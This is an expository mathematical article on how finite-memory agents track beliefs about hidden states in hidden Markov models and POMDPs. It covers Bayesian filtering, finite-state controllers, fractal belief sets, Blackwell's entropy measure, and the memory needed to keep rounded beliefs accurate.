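# Finite agents and beliefs that cannot be stored exactly

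## Beliefs about hidden states and the limits of finite memory

A belief state, or belief for short, is a probability distribution over the possible states of an environment, given everything an agent has observed and done so far. Control theorists and operations researchers have used the idea since the 1960s for agents that cannot directly observe what they need to know, such as a doctor who sees symptoms but not the disease. An agent that keeps its belief exactly can act as well as its observations allow. But even a small environment can produce infinitely many different beliefs, while any physical agent has only finitely many internal configurations, so it has to act on something coarser than the exact belief. This can reduce its reward and may also bias its judgements in a predictable direction.

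### Hidden states and the filter

The simplest setting is the hidden Markov model (HMM), a process whose hidden state changes with fixed probabilities and emits visible symbols. One example is a machine with a low-alarm regime and a high-alarm regime. At each step, an alarm sounds with probability 1/10 in the low-alarm regime and 9/10 in the high-alarm regime. The regime then switches with probability 1/5. The agent observes only whether the alarm sounds.

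The filter is the rule that turns the old belief and a new observation into the new belief. Let $p$ be the probability, just before a reading, that the machine is in the high-alarm regime. Bayes' rule corrects $p$ to

$c = \frac{9p}{1+8p}$ after an alarm, or $c = \frac{p}{9-8p}$ after silence,

and the possible switch of regime then gives the probability for the next step, $p' = \frac{4}{5}c + \frac{1}{5}(1-c)$.

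If the agent starts from even odds, one alarm raises its probability of the high-alarm regime from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a switch lowers its prediction to 0.74. On a second alarm, the high-alarm regime has weight 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.666 and the low-alarm regime 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026, so the corrected probability is about 0.96 and the new prediction about 0.78. The second alarm changes the prediction far less than the first. Because the regime may always switch, the prediction can never exceed 0.8, no matter how many alarms the agent hears.

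The numbers 0.9 and 0.74 both follow from the same alarm but concern different moments. In *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2024) call the predictive number, 0.74, the one-step predictor. An agent also has to carry this number from one reading to the next, which is why Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, build their memory states from predictive beliefs. In the alarm model, "belief" means the predictive number.

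Nothing the agent does affects the machine's regime. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a hidden Markov model in which the agent's actions affect the state and earn reward. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write its filter as

$b'(s') = \dfrac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$,

where $T$ is the chance that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, $O$ is the chance of observing $o$ on arrival, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one. Their example is a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that starts out equally unsure among the three blank cells, moves east and sees no goal has the belief (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After another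 eastward move and another blank cell it has (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The two observations were identical, and the belief sharpened because the agent knew which way it had tried to go. Actions therefore belong in memory too. Kim (2026), in *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control*, points out that in some systems no window of recent observations determines the belief unless the agent also keeps its past inputs.

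### Why the belief is enough

According to Kim, two histories that lead to the same belief give identical distributions over future states, observations and costs under any sequence of controls. An agent can therefore discard the history and keep only the belief without losing anything relevant to later choices. It can treat the belief as a fully visible state, because an action's expected reward is the average of its rewards across states, weighted by the belief, and the current belief and action determine the probabilities of the next belief. The best policy based on beliefs is then as good as the best policy based on whole histories.

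Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, with a correct model, the agent's belief equals the true probability of being in each state. The agent therefore isn't rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state, though it may seem to be at first. The argument depends throughout on the model being correct.

An agent that keeps only the most likely state can lose information it needs to choose the best action, as the same paper's tiger problem shows. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the reward door has a payoff of 10, opening the tiger's door has a payoff of −100, and listening has a payoff of −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected payoff of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so listening again is better.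 After two growls from the left, the probability is about 0.97 and the expected payoff is about +6.7, so opening the right-hand door is better, even though the most likely state is the same as before.

### What a finite memory cannot hold

A belief over $N$ states consists of $N$ probabilities that sum to one, so $N-1$ numbers determine it. The alarm model needs one number and a three-state model needs two. The belief has finite dimension, but the precision needed to store it exactly has no limit. Starting from even odds, the exact beliefs after one, two and three alarms are 37/50, 269/346 and 9761/12490, and the numerators and denominators keep growing.

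The claim that beliefs "cannot be finitely represented" can be put exactly. The reachable belief set contains every belief that some possible history can produce. A memory of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$ configurations. If the reachable set has more members than that, two histories with different beliefs must leave the memory in the same configuration, and if the set is infinite this happens for every $B$. Any single belief in the alarm model does have a finite description, since one can list the alarms and silences that led to it. No fixed length of description covers them all. (In some processes the reachable set is a fractal.)

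A belief can have a compact formula and still be impossible to store exactly. Suppose the hidden state is a position on a line. The belief is then a whole curve, and in general no finite list of numbers describes it. But if the dynamics are linear and the noise Gaussian, the curve is always a bell curve, and the Kalman–Bucy filter, the continuous-time form of the Kalman filter, stores just its mean and covariance. *A Guided Tour of the Equations of Nonlinear Filtering for Diffusion Processes* (Campillo and Corso, 2026) describes how the filter works. The mean shifts in proportion to the gap between the observation and its prediction. The covariance does not depend on the observations, so an engineer can compute it in advance. Infinitely many beliefs therefore share one short formula, but the mean is still a real number, and a digital implementation has to round it.

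Such filters are rare. Campillo and Corso cite a result of Mireille Chaleyat-Maurel and Dominique Michel that, roughly, one should not expect a generic nonlinear diffusion to have any. A small change to the problem can determine whether one exists. The "cubic sensor", which measures the cube of the hidden position plus noise, provably has no finite-dimensional filter. *A finite dimensional filter with exponential conditional density* (2009) keeps the cubic measurement but gives the hidden state a specially designed drift. The belief is then a density proportional to $\exp[Y_t x^3 - (1+\frac{1}{2}t)x^6]$, which depends only on the accumulated observation $Y_t$ and the time $t$.

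### Three sources of difficulty

The alarm model is small enough that an agent can store all its probabilities and compute each update with a few multiplications. The only difficulty is that the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that an agent is smaller than the environment that contains it, so it cannot store an accurate, detailed model of that environment. The true environment is then not among the agent's hypotheses (a failure of realizability), and the question of how precisely to store the belief hardly arises.

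An agent can also have a correct model but lack the computation to work out all its consequences. For example, it may know every rule of a deterministic game but not which moves lead to which outcomes. The agent then has logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that already follow from what it knows.

These limits have different remedies. Extra bits let the agent in the alarm model store its belief more precisely, but they don't help an agent that is short of computing time. Most real agents presumably face all of these limits at once, which is a good reason to study them separately.

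### Memory states and finite-state controllers

A memory state is one of the finitely many labels that a bounded agent can carry from one step to the next. A finite-state controller is a policy that chooses actions and updates its memory using only a fixed number of these states. In Kutay and colleagues' version, a $B$-bit controller has at most $2^B$ memory states. It chooses an action based on the current memory state and observation, then chooses the next memory state based on those two and the action. The current observation does not count toward the $B$ bits.

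The labels need not stand for beliefs. The optimal controller for the tiger problem listens until one side has growled twice more than the other, then opens the opposite door. It needs a small counter and no probabilities. Yet an agent that kept listening could reach infinitely many beliefs, one for every possible lead of left over right. An agent with finite memory can therefore act optimally even when infinitely many beliefs are reachable. The amount of memory needed depends on the details of the task. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose from two growls to five.

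Hansen notes in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* that some problems may have no optimal finite-state controller over an infinite horizon. His algorithm finds a controller within any chosen margin of the optimum after finitely many rounds of improvement, though that controller can have hundreds of memory states even for small problems.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions that together ensure an agent loses nothing by using its memory state instead of the full history. The memory state must be as good as the full history for predicting both the expected reward of each action and the next memory state. The belief meets both conditions, while a window of recent observations generally does not.

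A memory state that cannot store the exact belief still implies a belief, which is the distribution over hidden states given that memory state alone. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two for language-model agents that compress a long interaction into a summary, where the belief given the summary replaces the belief given the history.

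### Loss and bias

Loss is forgone reward. Kutay and colleagues define the loss due to memory as the value of the best policy with full history minus the value of the best $B$-bit controller. This loss is never negative, and it does not show which way the controller errs. Systematic bias is a deviation from a stated benchmark that has a predictable direction and does not average out. The choice of benchmark matters, and there are three natural ones: the full-memory Bayesian (an agent that has the same model and observations but stores its belief exactly), the best agent with the same memory, and the actual frequencies of events.

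Suppose an agent in the alarm model remembers only the latest reading. In the long run the regimes are equally common, so an alarm is followed by the high-alarm regime 74% of the time. After an alarm, the agent assigns that regime a probability of 0.74, which matches the actual frequency and is therefore unbiased. A full-memory Bayesian who started at even odds two readings ago would assign 0.78 if both readings were alarms and 0.66 if the earlier one was silence. Compared with the Bayesian's, the agent's probability is too low in the first case and too high in the second, but the errors cancel when weighted by how often each case occurs (69% and 31%).

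Suppose the agent can shut the machine down for the next step, which does not affect the regime and is worthwhile only if the probability of the high-alarm regime exceeds 0.76. The full-memory Bayesian shuts the machine down whenever the last two readings were alarms. The forgetful agent never does, so its actions are biased towards leaving the machine running even though its beliefs are right on average. The best agent that remembers only the latest reading never shuts the machine down either, so the forgetful agent does not deviate from that benchmark. Remembering one more reading would remove the whole loss here, even though the set of reachable beliefs is infinite.

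It is just as easy to construct an example in which an agent's beliefs are biased but its decisions are no worse. An agent that ignores the possibility of a switch holds a belief of 0.9 after an alarm, when the correct probability is 0.74. If shutting down is the better choice whenever the probability is above 0.6, the agent still makes every decision exactly as the full-memory Bayesian does.

The full-memory Bayesian's beliefs match actual frequencies only while its model is correct. If regimes persisted with probability 3/5, the high-alarm regime would follow an alarm 58% of the time, but a Bayesian who started from even odds and assumed a persistence of 4/5 would put that probability at 74%.

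"The best agent with the same memory" is ambiguous. One can fix the rule for updating memory and optimise only the actions, or optimise both. The best agent also depends on whether agents may randomise or consult a clock. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells in which the right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, while the wrong one gives −1 and sends it back to the start. The observations do not identify the cell. An agent with a clock can follow a fixed schedule and never err, for a total of 10 when each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The best fixed deterministic rule based on the current observation alone earns about 4. In another of their examples, where the agent observes nothing, the best fixed rule chooses one of its two actions at random, with probability of about 0.39. The controllers of Kutay and colleagues may change their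 rules over time, which gives them the benefit of a clock, whereas Hansen's may not, so the same number of memory states can set quite different standards.

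## How a simple process produces infinitely many beliefs

Each reading in the alarm model changes the agent's belief $p$ by one of two fixed formulas, which combine the two steps of the filter:

$A(p) = 0.2 + \frac{5.4\,p}{1+8p}$ after an alarm, or $S(p) = 0.2 + \frac{0.6\,p}{9-8p}$ after silence.

Every belief the agent can reach comes from applying $A$ and $S$ in some order.

Starting from even odds, an alarm moves the belief to 0.74 and a silence moves it to 0.26. Two readings lead to 0.777 (two alarms), 0.656 (silence, then an alarm), 0.344 (an alarm, then silence) or 0.223 (two silences). The two mixed histories contain the same readings but produce different beliefs, because the older reading counts for less when the regime may have switched since. If the regime never switched, an alarm and a silence would cancel, like growls from opposite sides in the tiger problem, and $t$ readings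 could produce only $t+1$ different beliefs. Because the regime can switch, the order of the readings matters, and $t$ readings can produce as many as $2^t$ beliefs.

### One map for each symbol

The set of all possible beliefs over $N$ states is called the probability simplex. For two states it is a line segment and for three it is a triangle. Let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability that the process moves from state $i$ to state $j$ and emits the symbol $x$. If the current belief is the row vector $b$, then $x$ appears with probability

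$p_x(b) = b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}$, and the next belief is $f_x(b) = \dfrac{b\,T^{(x)}}{p_x(b)}$,

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. So there is one map of the simplex for each symbol. The process applies these maps at random, with probabilities that depend on the current belief. In the alarm model an alarm has probability $0.1+0.8p$, so $A$ is more likely to come next when the agent already expects the high-alarm regime. (A POMDP has one map for each pair of action and observation, and the agent's policy affects which maps it meets.)

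Mathematicians call such a set of randomly applied maps an iterated function system. These systems are a standard way to draw fractals. One starts at any point, repeatedly applies a shrinking map chosen at random, and plots each point reached. *Hidden Markov Process* (Rezaeian, 2006) represented belief updating in this form, and *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) extended the approach to a broad class of hidden Markov models.

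The maps have to bring beliefs closer together, at least over long stretches. In the alarm model, this is easiest to see using log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. An alarm adds $\log 9$ to the log-odds and silence subtracts it, so Bayes' rule moves any two beliefs by the same amount and leaves the distance between them unchanged. Accounting for a possible switch of regime then pulls both beliefs towards even odds and shrinks that distance to at most 0.6 of its previous value. For general models, Jurgens and Crutchfield rely on Birkhoff's 1957 theorem that every matrix with positive entries shrinks distances of this kind. The starting belief matters less with every reading, and the agent's beliefs settle towards a fixed set, called the attractor of the system.

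### The gaps in the alarm model

After the first reading, the belief always lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Applying $A$ to that range gives beliefs from 0.615 to 0.784, and applying $S$ gives beliefs from 0.216 to 0.385. These intervals don't overlap, so the agent's exact belief determines the last reading. Both maps are strictly increasing, so each reading can be undone to recover the belief before it, all the way back to the start. Different histories therefore produce different beliefs, and $t$ readings give exactly $2^t$ possible beliefs, more than a million for $t = 20$.

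The same splitting happens at smaller scales. In the long run the belief stays between 0.218 and 0.782, the limits of endless silence and endless alarms, and the last two readings divide that range into four pieces:

| Last two readings, older first | Range of beliefs | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| silence, silence | 0.218 to 0.237 | 35% |
| alarm, silence | 0.295 to 0.371 | 15% |
| silence, alarm | 0.629 to 0.705 | 15% |
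| alarm, alarm | 0.763 to 0.782 | 35% |

The third-last reading splits each piece in two again, with a gap in between, and each earlier reading does the same. Infinitely many splits leave a Cantor set, which has uncountably many points but contains no interval.

An agent can reach only countably many beliefs after finitely many observations, because all finite histories can be listed. The Cantor set consists of the limits that these beliefs approach, which are the beliefs of an agent that has been watching forever. When researchers call a reachable belief set uncountable, they usually mean this limiting set. The distinction hardly matters for an agent with $B$ bits of memory, since both sets are too large to store.

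### Blackwell's measure

The mathematician David Blackwell came across these sets in the 1950s while working on a different problem. His paper "The entropy of functions of finite-state Markov chains" appeared in 1957, in the proceedings of a conference held at Liblice, Czechoslovakia, in November 1956, according to the bibliography in Celebratio Mathematica's *Information theory*. He wanted the entropy rate of a hidden Markov process, which is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who knows the whole past. When the states are visible there is a short formula for it. When they are hidden, Blackwell showed that

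$h = -\displaystyle\int \sum_x p_x(b)\,\log p_x(b)\;d\mu(b)$.

One computes the uncertainty about the next symbol for each belief, then averages these uncertainties over beliefs, weighted by $\mu$. This weight, now called the Blackwell measure, is the long-run share of time the belief spends in each part of the simplex. Marcus, Petersen and Weissman point out in *Entropy of Hidden Markov Processes and Connections to Dynamical Systems* that the uncertainty being averaged is a very simple function of the belief, while the measure is typically very complicated and usually singular, meaning that all its weight sits on a set of zero length (or area, or volume).

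The last column of the table above is a coarse picture of this measure. The two outer pieces are only a quarter as wide as the inner ones but hold 69% of the weight. In the alarm model, the entropy rate is about 0.612 nats per reading, or 0.88 bits. Someone who kept no record of past readings would have one bit of uncertainty per reading, so even a perfect memory removes only about an eighth of it. Jurgens and Crutchfield avoid the integral by simulating a long sequence of symbols, updating the belief after each one, and averaging the uncertainty over the sequence.

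### Fractal dimension

Infinite belief sets differ greatly in how crowded they are, and a fractal dimension called the box-counting dimension measures this. We cover the simplex with a grid of cells of width $\varepsilon$ and count the cells that contain at least one belief. If the count grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as the cells shrink, the dimension is $d$. It is 0 for a finite set, 1 for a line segment and 2 for a filled triangle.

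The information dimension also accounts for how often the agent visits each cell. It is the number $d_1$ for which the entropy of the occupied cell grows like $d_1\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Rarely visited cells add little to the entropy, so the information dimension is never larger than the box-counting dimension. The next section explains how these exponents translate into bits for a given accuracy.

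The best-known case is the middle-third Cantor set. One removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After $t$ rounds there are $2^t$ pieces of length $3^{-t}$, so the set's dimension is $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.631$. Jurgens and Crutchfield give a hidden Markov model with two states and two symbols, a square and a triangle, for which an observing agent's beliefs form exactly this set. If $b$ is the probability the agent assigns to the first state, a square changes it to $b/3$ and a triangle changes it to $(b+2)/3$. An agent that starts at 1/2 moves to 1/6 or 5/6, then to 1/18, 5/18, 13/18 or 17/18. These are the midpoints of the pieces that remain after each round.

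The same reasoning works for any two-state model whose maps don't overlap. After $t$ readings there are about $e^{ht}$ typical histories, since $h$ is the rate at which the process generates new information. Each history confines the belief to a piece of width about $e^{-|\lambda|t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the slope of the maps. Setting $\varepsilon = e^{-|\lambda| t}$ gives $\varepsilon^{-h/|\lambda|}$ typical pieces, so the information dimension is

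$d = \dfrac{h}{|\lambda|}$.

*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) gives this formula and a generalisation to more than two states, with one exponent per dimension of the simplex. When the two symbols in the Cantor example are equally likely, $h=\log 2$ and $\lambda = -\log 3$, which gives 0.631 again. If one symbol appears 90% of the time, the same beliefs remain possible and the box-counting dimension doesn't change, but the information dimension falls to about 0.30.

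In the alarm model, the slope of either map is $0.054/q^2$, where $q$ is the probability the agent gave the reading it then observed. An expected reading ($q \approx 0.73$) shrinks a small difference between two beliefs to about a tenth, while a surprising one ($q \approx 0.27$) leaves about 70% of it. Since $h$ is the average of $-\log q$, the exponent is $\lambda = \log 0.054 + 2h \approx -1.694$ and the information dimension is $0.612/1.694 \approx 0.36$. The box-counting dimension is larger, about 0.54, because the agent spends most of its time in the narrow outer pieces. Making the cells a thousand times narrower multiplies the number of occupied cells by only about forty.

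### Three hidden states

With three states, the beliefs lie in a triangle and can form much richer patterns. Researchers have also found some of these patterns in the internal activity of trained neural networks. One of Jurgens and Crutchfield's models produces the Sierpinski triangle, which consists of three half-size copies of itself. Its three maps are equally likely and each halves all distances, so the dimension is $\log 3/\log 2 \approx 1.585$. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2017) estimates box-counting dimensions of about 0.3, 1.8 and 1.9 for three other three-state models by counting occupied cells. It plots more than 21 million beliefs for the last model.

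Jurgens and Crutchfield also studied a family of models that works like the alarm model with a third regime. The hidden state moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$. The symbol then matches the new state with probability $\alpha$ and each of the other two states with probability $(1-\alpha)/2$. The belief set is infinite for most settings but finite in two cases. When $x = 1/3$, the new state doesn't depend on the previous one, so only the latest symbol matters and there are three beliefs. When $\alpha = 1/3$, the symbols carry no information and the belief never changes.

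As $x$ nears 1/3, the maps flatten and the dimension falls smoothly to zero. As $\alpha$ nears 1/3, the belief set shrinks into a tiny region around the centre of the triangle, but if $x$ is below about 0.15, its dimension stays close to 2 and drops to zero only when $\alpha$ is exactly 1/3. Just before that point, an agent would have infinitely many beliefs that are all nearly the same. Dimension describes how the cell count grows as the grid gets finer, and by itself it indicates little about how far apart the beliefs are.

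### Why overlapping maps cause trouble

The formula $d = h/|\lambda|$ assumes that different histories lead to different beliefs. Suppose the alarm were less reliable and sounded with probability 3/5 in the high-alarm regime and 2/5 in the low-alarm regime. In the long run the belief would stay between 0.368 and 0.632. An alarm would put it between 0.479 and 0.632, and silence would put it between 0.368 and 0.521. A belief of 0.5 could follow either reading. The two intervals together cover the whole range without a gap, so the reachable beliefs come arbitrarily close to every number in it.

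Here $h/|\lambda|$ is about 1.25, although no set on a line can have a dimension above 1. The entropy rate measures how fast the number of typical histories grows, and when the histories' pieces of the line overlap, counting histories counts the same parts of the line several times. The ratio is then only an upper bound on the dimension, and it can be far too high. In the three-state family with $\alpha=1/3$ and small $x$, the corresponding formula gives 2 for a set that contains a single point and so has dimension 0.

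Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, propose correcting the formula to $d = (h-h_a)/|\lambda|$, where the ambiguity rate $h_a$ is the uncertainty that remains about the previous belief and the latest symbol once the new belief is known. In the original alarm model $h_a = 0$, because the new belief determines both. For an example with two hidden states and three symbols, one of which is equally likely in either state, they compute an entropy rate of 1.56 bits and an ambiguity rate of 0.45 bits. These give a dimension of 0.98, compared with about 1.38 without the correction. Their argument for the correction is heuristic in one dimension, and they only conjecture that it holds in more.

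Overlap can also change the character of the Blackwell measure. *Typical absolute continuity for classes of dynamically defined measures* (2021) applies general results to symmetric two-state chains seen through noise, a family that includes the alarm model. Absolute continuity means that the beliefs have an ordinary probability density, like a bell curve, so they are not concentrated on a fractal.

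### When different beliefs predict the same future

In Jurgens and Crutchfield's Cantor example, the next symbol is a square or a triangle with probability 1/2 each, whatever the hidden state, so the output is a sequence of fair coin tosses. An agent that tracks the hidden state passes through infinitely many beliefs, but none of them helps it predict any future symbol.

A predictive state is a class of histories that give the same probabilities for every future. The fair coin has only one. A belief about the hidden state determines the probabilities of all future symbols, so there cannot be more predictive states than beliefs, but there can be far fewer. The alarm model has equally many of each, because the chance of an alarm is $0.1+0.8p$, so different beliefs always give different forecasts. Jurgens and Crutchfield use the same check in general. If different beliefs always give different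 probabilities for the next symbol, then each belief is its own predictive state.

Statistical complexity measures the memory a process requires. It is the entropy of the process's predictive states, roughly the average number of bits needed to record which one the process is in. If the predictive states form an uncountable set, this entropy is infinite. Jurgens and Crutchfield therefore measure how fast the entropy grows when the states are recorded on finer and finer grids. This rate is the information dimension of the predictive states, which they call the statistical complexity dimension. It is about 0.36 for the alarm model. For the Cantor example it is 0, even though the beliefs about the hidden state have dimension 0.631.

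They describe such exceptions as rare, and a small change to the model shows why. If a square has probability 0.51 in the first hidden state and 0.49 in the second, the forecast depends slightly on the belief, and the number of predictive states jumps from one to infinity. Tracking the belief helps very little in practice, since even an agent that does so perfectly can guess at most 51% of the symbols correctly.

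*Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026), which uses the alarm model as an example, shows when finite memory is enough to predict a two-state model exactly, provided every transition and every symbol has positive probability. If the next regime doesn't depend on the current one, or if both regimes emit symbols with the same probabilities, the output is a sequence of independent draws and one memory state predicts it perfectly. In every other case, no finite number of memory states is enough for exact prediction, and better accuracy requires more of them. The result doesn't cover the Cantor example because it assumes that the symbol depends only on the current regime and has no further link to the next one. In the Cantor example, the symbol also carries information about which state comes next.

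### When the set is finite

The main condition for a finite set of beliefs is that the current state and the emitted symbol together determine the next state. Models with this property are called unifilar. Once an agent knows the state of a unifilar model, it knows the state from then on, and its belief only jumps between the corners of the simplex. For example, if every alarm put the machine into the high-alarm regime and every silence put it into the low-alarm regime, the agent would have just two possible beliefs after its first reading. A unifilar model can still produce other beliefs before the agent knows the state, but Jurgens and Crutchfield leave these temporary beliefs out of their dimension.

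Some models fall in between, with a belief set that is infinite but easy to describe. In Jurgens and Crutchfield's "simple nonunifilar source", the first hidden state always emits a triangle, then stays or moves to the second state with equal probability. The second state either emits a triangle and stays, or emits a square and returns to the first, with equal probability. After seeing a square, the agent therefore knows that the process is in the first state. If $n$ triangles follow, the probability of the second state is $n/(n+1)$, so the agent only has to count triangles. The count has no upper limit, but long runs are rare and the information dimension is 0.

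Uncountable sets are the usual case. Marzen and Crutchfield call processes with infinite statistical complexity more "typical" than those with finite complexity, and Jurgens and Crutchfield say that predictive models of hidden Markov processes are "generically" infinite. Both claims are about the space of all possible parameters. A finite set depends on some probabilities being exactly zero or exactly equal, and almost any small change to those probabilities breaks the condition. We can't infer from these claims how often finite sets occur in the models people build, which often contain exact zeros because a rule or mechanism forbids certain transitions.

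*Intrinsic computation of a Monod-Wyman-Changeux molecule* (Marzen, 2017) models a biological sensor, a protein that binds signal molecules and switches between an active and an inactive form. An observer sees only whether the protein is active. If it can switch only when nothing is bound to it, every switch reveals the hidden state, and the predictive state consists of the current form and the time since the last switch. If it can also switch with a molecule bound, however rarely, no sequence of observations ever reveals the hidden state, and each past is a separate predictive state. This added switching makes the statistical complexity jump from finite to infinite, but it barely changes the sensor's average activity at each signal concentration or its response to a concentration that rises and falls.

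### What a decision needs

Suppose an agent watching the Cantor process can bet at even odds on the current hidden state. It needs no memory to predict the next symbol and unlimited memory to store its exact belief, but one bit is enough to bet as well as if it knew that belief exactly. The probability of the first state is at most 1/3 after a square and at least 2/3 after a triangle, so the agent only needs to remember the last symbol, betting on the first state after a triangle and against it after a square.

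The gaps in the alarm model have the same effect. If shutting the machine down for one step is worthwhile whenever the probability of the high-alarm regime exceeds 0.5, the agent can decide from the last reading alone. A threshold of 0.76 falls in the gap between 0.705 and 0.763, so an agent with that threshold needed to remember only two readings. Since the Cantor set has zero length, a threshold picked at random almost certainly falls in a gap at some level, and some fixed number of recent readings is then enough to decide perfectly. The closer the threshold is to the set, the more readings the agent may need.

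With the less reliable alarm, there are no gaps. For almost any threshold between 0.368 and 0.632, and any fixed number of recent readings, two histories can share all of those readings but lead to beliefs on opposite sides of the threshold. An agent that remembers only those readings will sometimes choose wrongly. Each mistake loses little when the agent remembers many readings, because both beliefs are then close to the threshold, where the two actions are worth almost the same.

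## How much memory keeps an approximate belief accurate

Suppose an agent in the alarm model rounds its belief after every reading to the nearest value on a fixed grid. Each rounding adds a small error, which carries into the next update. The belief can still be accurate after a million readings, because each update shrinks the errors left by earlier roundings.

### Why rounding errors need not accumulate

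A convenient measure of error here is the Hilbert distance. For two beliefs $u$ and $w$ that give every state a positive probability, it is

$d_H(u,w) = \log\dfrac{\max_i\,(u_i/w_i)}{\min_i\,(u_i/w_i)}$.

For example, the beliefs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) have ratios 1.25, 0.75 and 1, so their Hilbert distance is log(1.25/0.75), or about 0.51. With only two states, the Hilbert distance is the difference in log-odds. Beliefs that are close by this measure also have similar probabilities. At a distance of 0.1, no probability can differ by more than 0.025.

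Bayes' rule never increases this distance, and the possible change of hidden state then shrinks it, as in the alarm model. After each step it is at most $\kappa$ times its previous value, where

$\kappa = \tanh\frac{\Delta}{4}$.

Here $\Delta$ is the largest Hilbert distance between any two rows of the table of transition probabilities. The formula comes from Birkhoff's theorem. If every transition has positive probability, $\kappa$ is below 1. In the alarm model the rows are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), whose entries have ratios 4 and 1/4, so $\Delta = \log 16$ and $\kappa = 0.6$, the same factor as in the previous section.

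Now let $e_t$ be the Hilbert distance between the exact belief and the stored one, and suppose that each rounding moves the stored belief by at most $\eta$. The update shrinks the old error and the rounding adds a new one, so

$e_{t+1} \le \kappa e_t + \eta$.

If the agent starts with the exact belief, then $e_1 \le \eta$, $e_2 \le \eta + \kappa\eta$, and in general

$e_t \le \eta\,(1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots) = \dfrac{\eta}{1-\kappa}$.

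In the alarm model, the total error therefore never exceeds 2.5 times the largest single rounding error, no matter how many readings the agent hears.

The real errors are often smaller. After one alarm the exact belief is 0.740, and an agent whose grid points are about 0.04 apart in log-odds stores it as 0.737, an error of 0.016 in log-odds. A second alarm shrinks that error to 0.002, far below the new error of up to 0.02 that the next rounding may add. (Boyen and Koller's method for beliefs about many variables, which the next section describes, relies on a similar contraction.)

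### Answering questions about the future

An agent whose belief is accurate in this sense can accurately estimate the probability of any future observations. The probability of a future event is $\sum_i b_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the event's probability if the current state is $i$. If every stored $b_i$ is within some factor of its correct value, the weighted sum is within the same factor of its correct value. The logarithm of the estimated probability is therefore off by at most the Hilbert distance, even if the event is very rare or far in the future. For example, if the distance is 0.1, the agent's estimate of the chance of a thousand silences in a row is off by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11.

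Feng and Meng use this to bound the memory an agent needs. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the agent rounds with $\eta = (1-\kappa)\varepsilon$. For a model with $N$ hidden states, the grid has $N-1$ dimensions and needs a number of points proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(N-1)}$, so storing one point takes about $(N-1)\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits plus a constant. The number of bits doesn't depend on how long the agent has been running or how far ahead it must look. For two-state models in which all transitions and symbols have positive probability, they also prove that every method needs at least order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, except in the trivial cases where the output is a sequence of independent draws.

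For the alarm model with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rounding error must be at most 0.04. Feng and Meng divide the range of beliefs from 0.2 to 0.8 into 70 equal steps in log-odds. This gives 71 grid points, and an extra state for the exact starting belief makes 72 states. The agent can reach only 29 of them, so five bits are enough.

Feng and Meng also show that at least six memory states are necessary. If two histories lead to the same memory state, the agent must give the same answers after both. Each answer may be off by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, so the true probabilities after the two histories can differ by a factor of at most $e^{0.2}$. They find six histories of five readings each such that, for any two of them, the probability of two more alarms or of two more silences differs by more than this factor, so each history needs its own memory state.

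The agent can use fewer memory states than rounding needs by keeping only its last three readings and computing its belief as if it had been at even odds just before them. Checking all eight possible windows shows that the log-odds are never off by more than 0.098. The error is largest when the three readings alternate, because surprising readings shrink old differences the least. This method uses 8 memory states, plus 7 more for histories of fewer than three readings, so the smallest sufficient number is between 6 and 15.

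The fractal dimensions in the previous section determine how fast the memory requirement grows as $\varepsilon$ falls. Every belief the agent can reach needs a memory state close to it, so each halving of the error requires $d$ more bits, where $d$ is the box-counting dimension. In the alarm model $d$ is about 0.54, so a thousandfold improvement in accuracy requires about 5.4 more bits, compared with 10 for an even grid that also covers the gaps. If the agent can use shorter codes for common beliefs, each halving adds about 0.36 bits on average, which is the information dimension. A memory of fixed size must also have room for the rare beliefs, so the box-counting dimension is the relevant one when designing it.

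### Generating a long future

Sometimes an agent has to produce a plausible future instead of answering a question about it. It might simulate 100 readings by drawing the first from its forecast, updating its belief as if it had observed that reading, drawing the next, and so on. Feng and Meng show that if the agent's starting state and output together determine its memory state at every step, the memory it needs grows with the length $T$ of the simulation, as $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ instead of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

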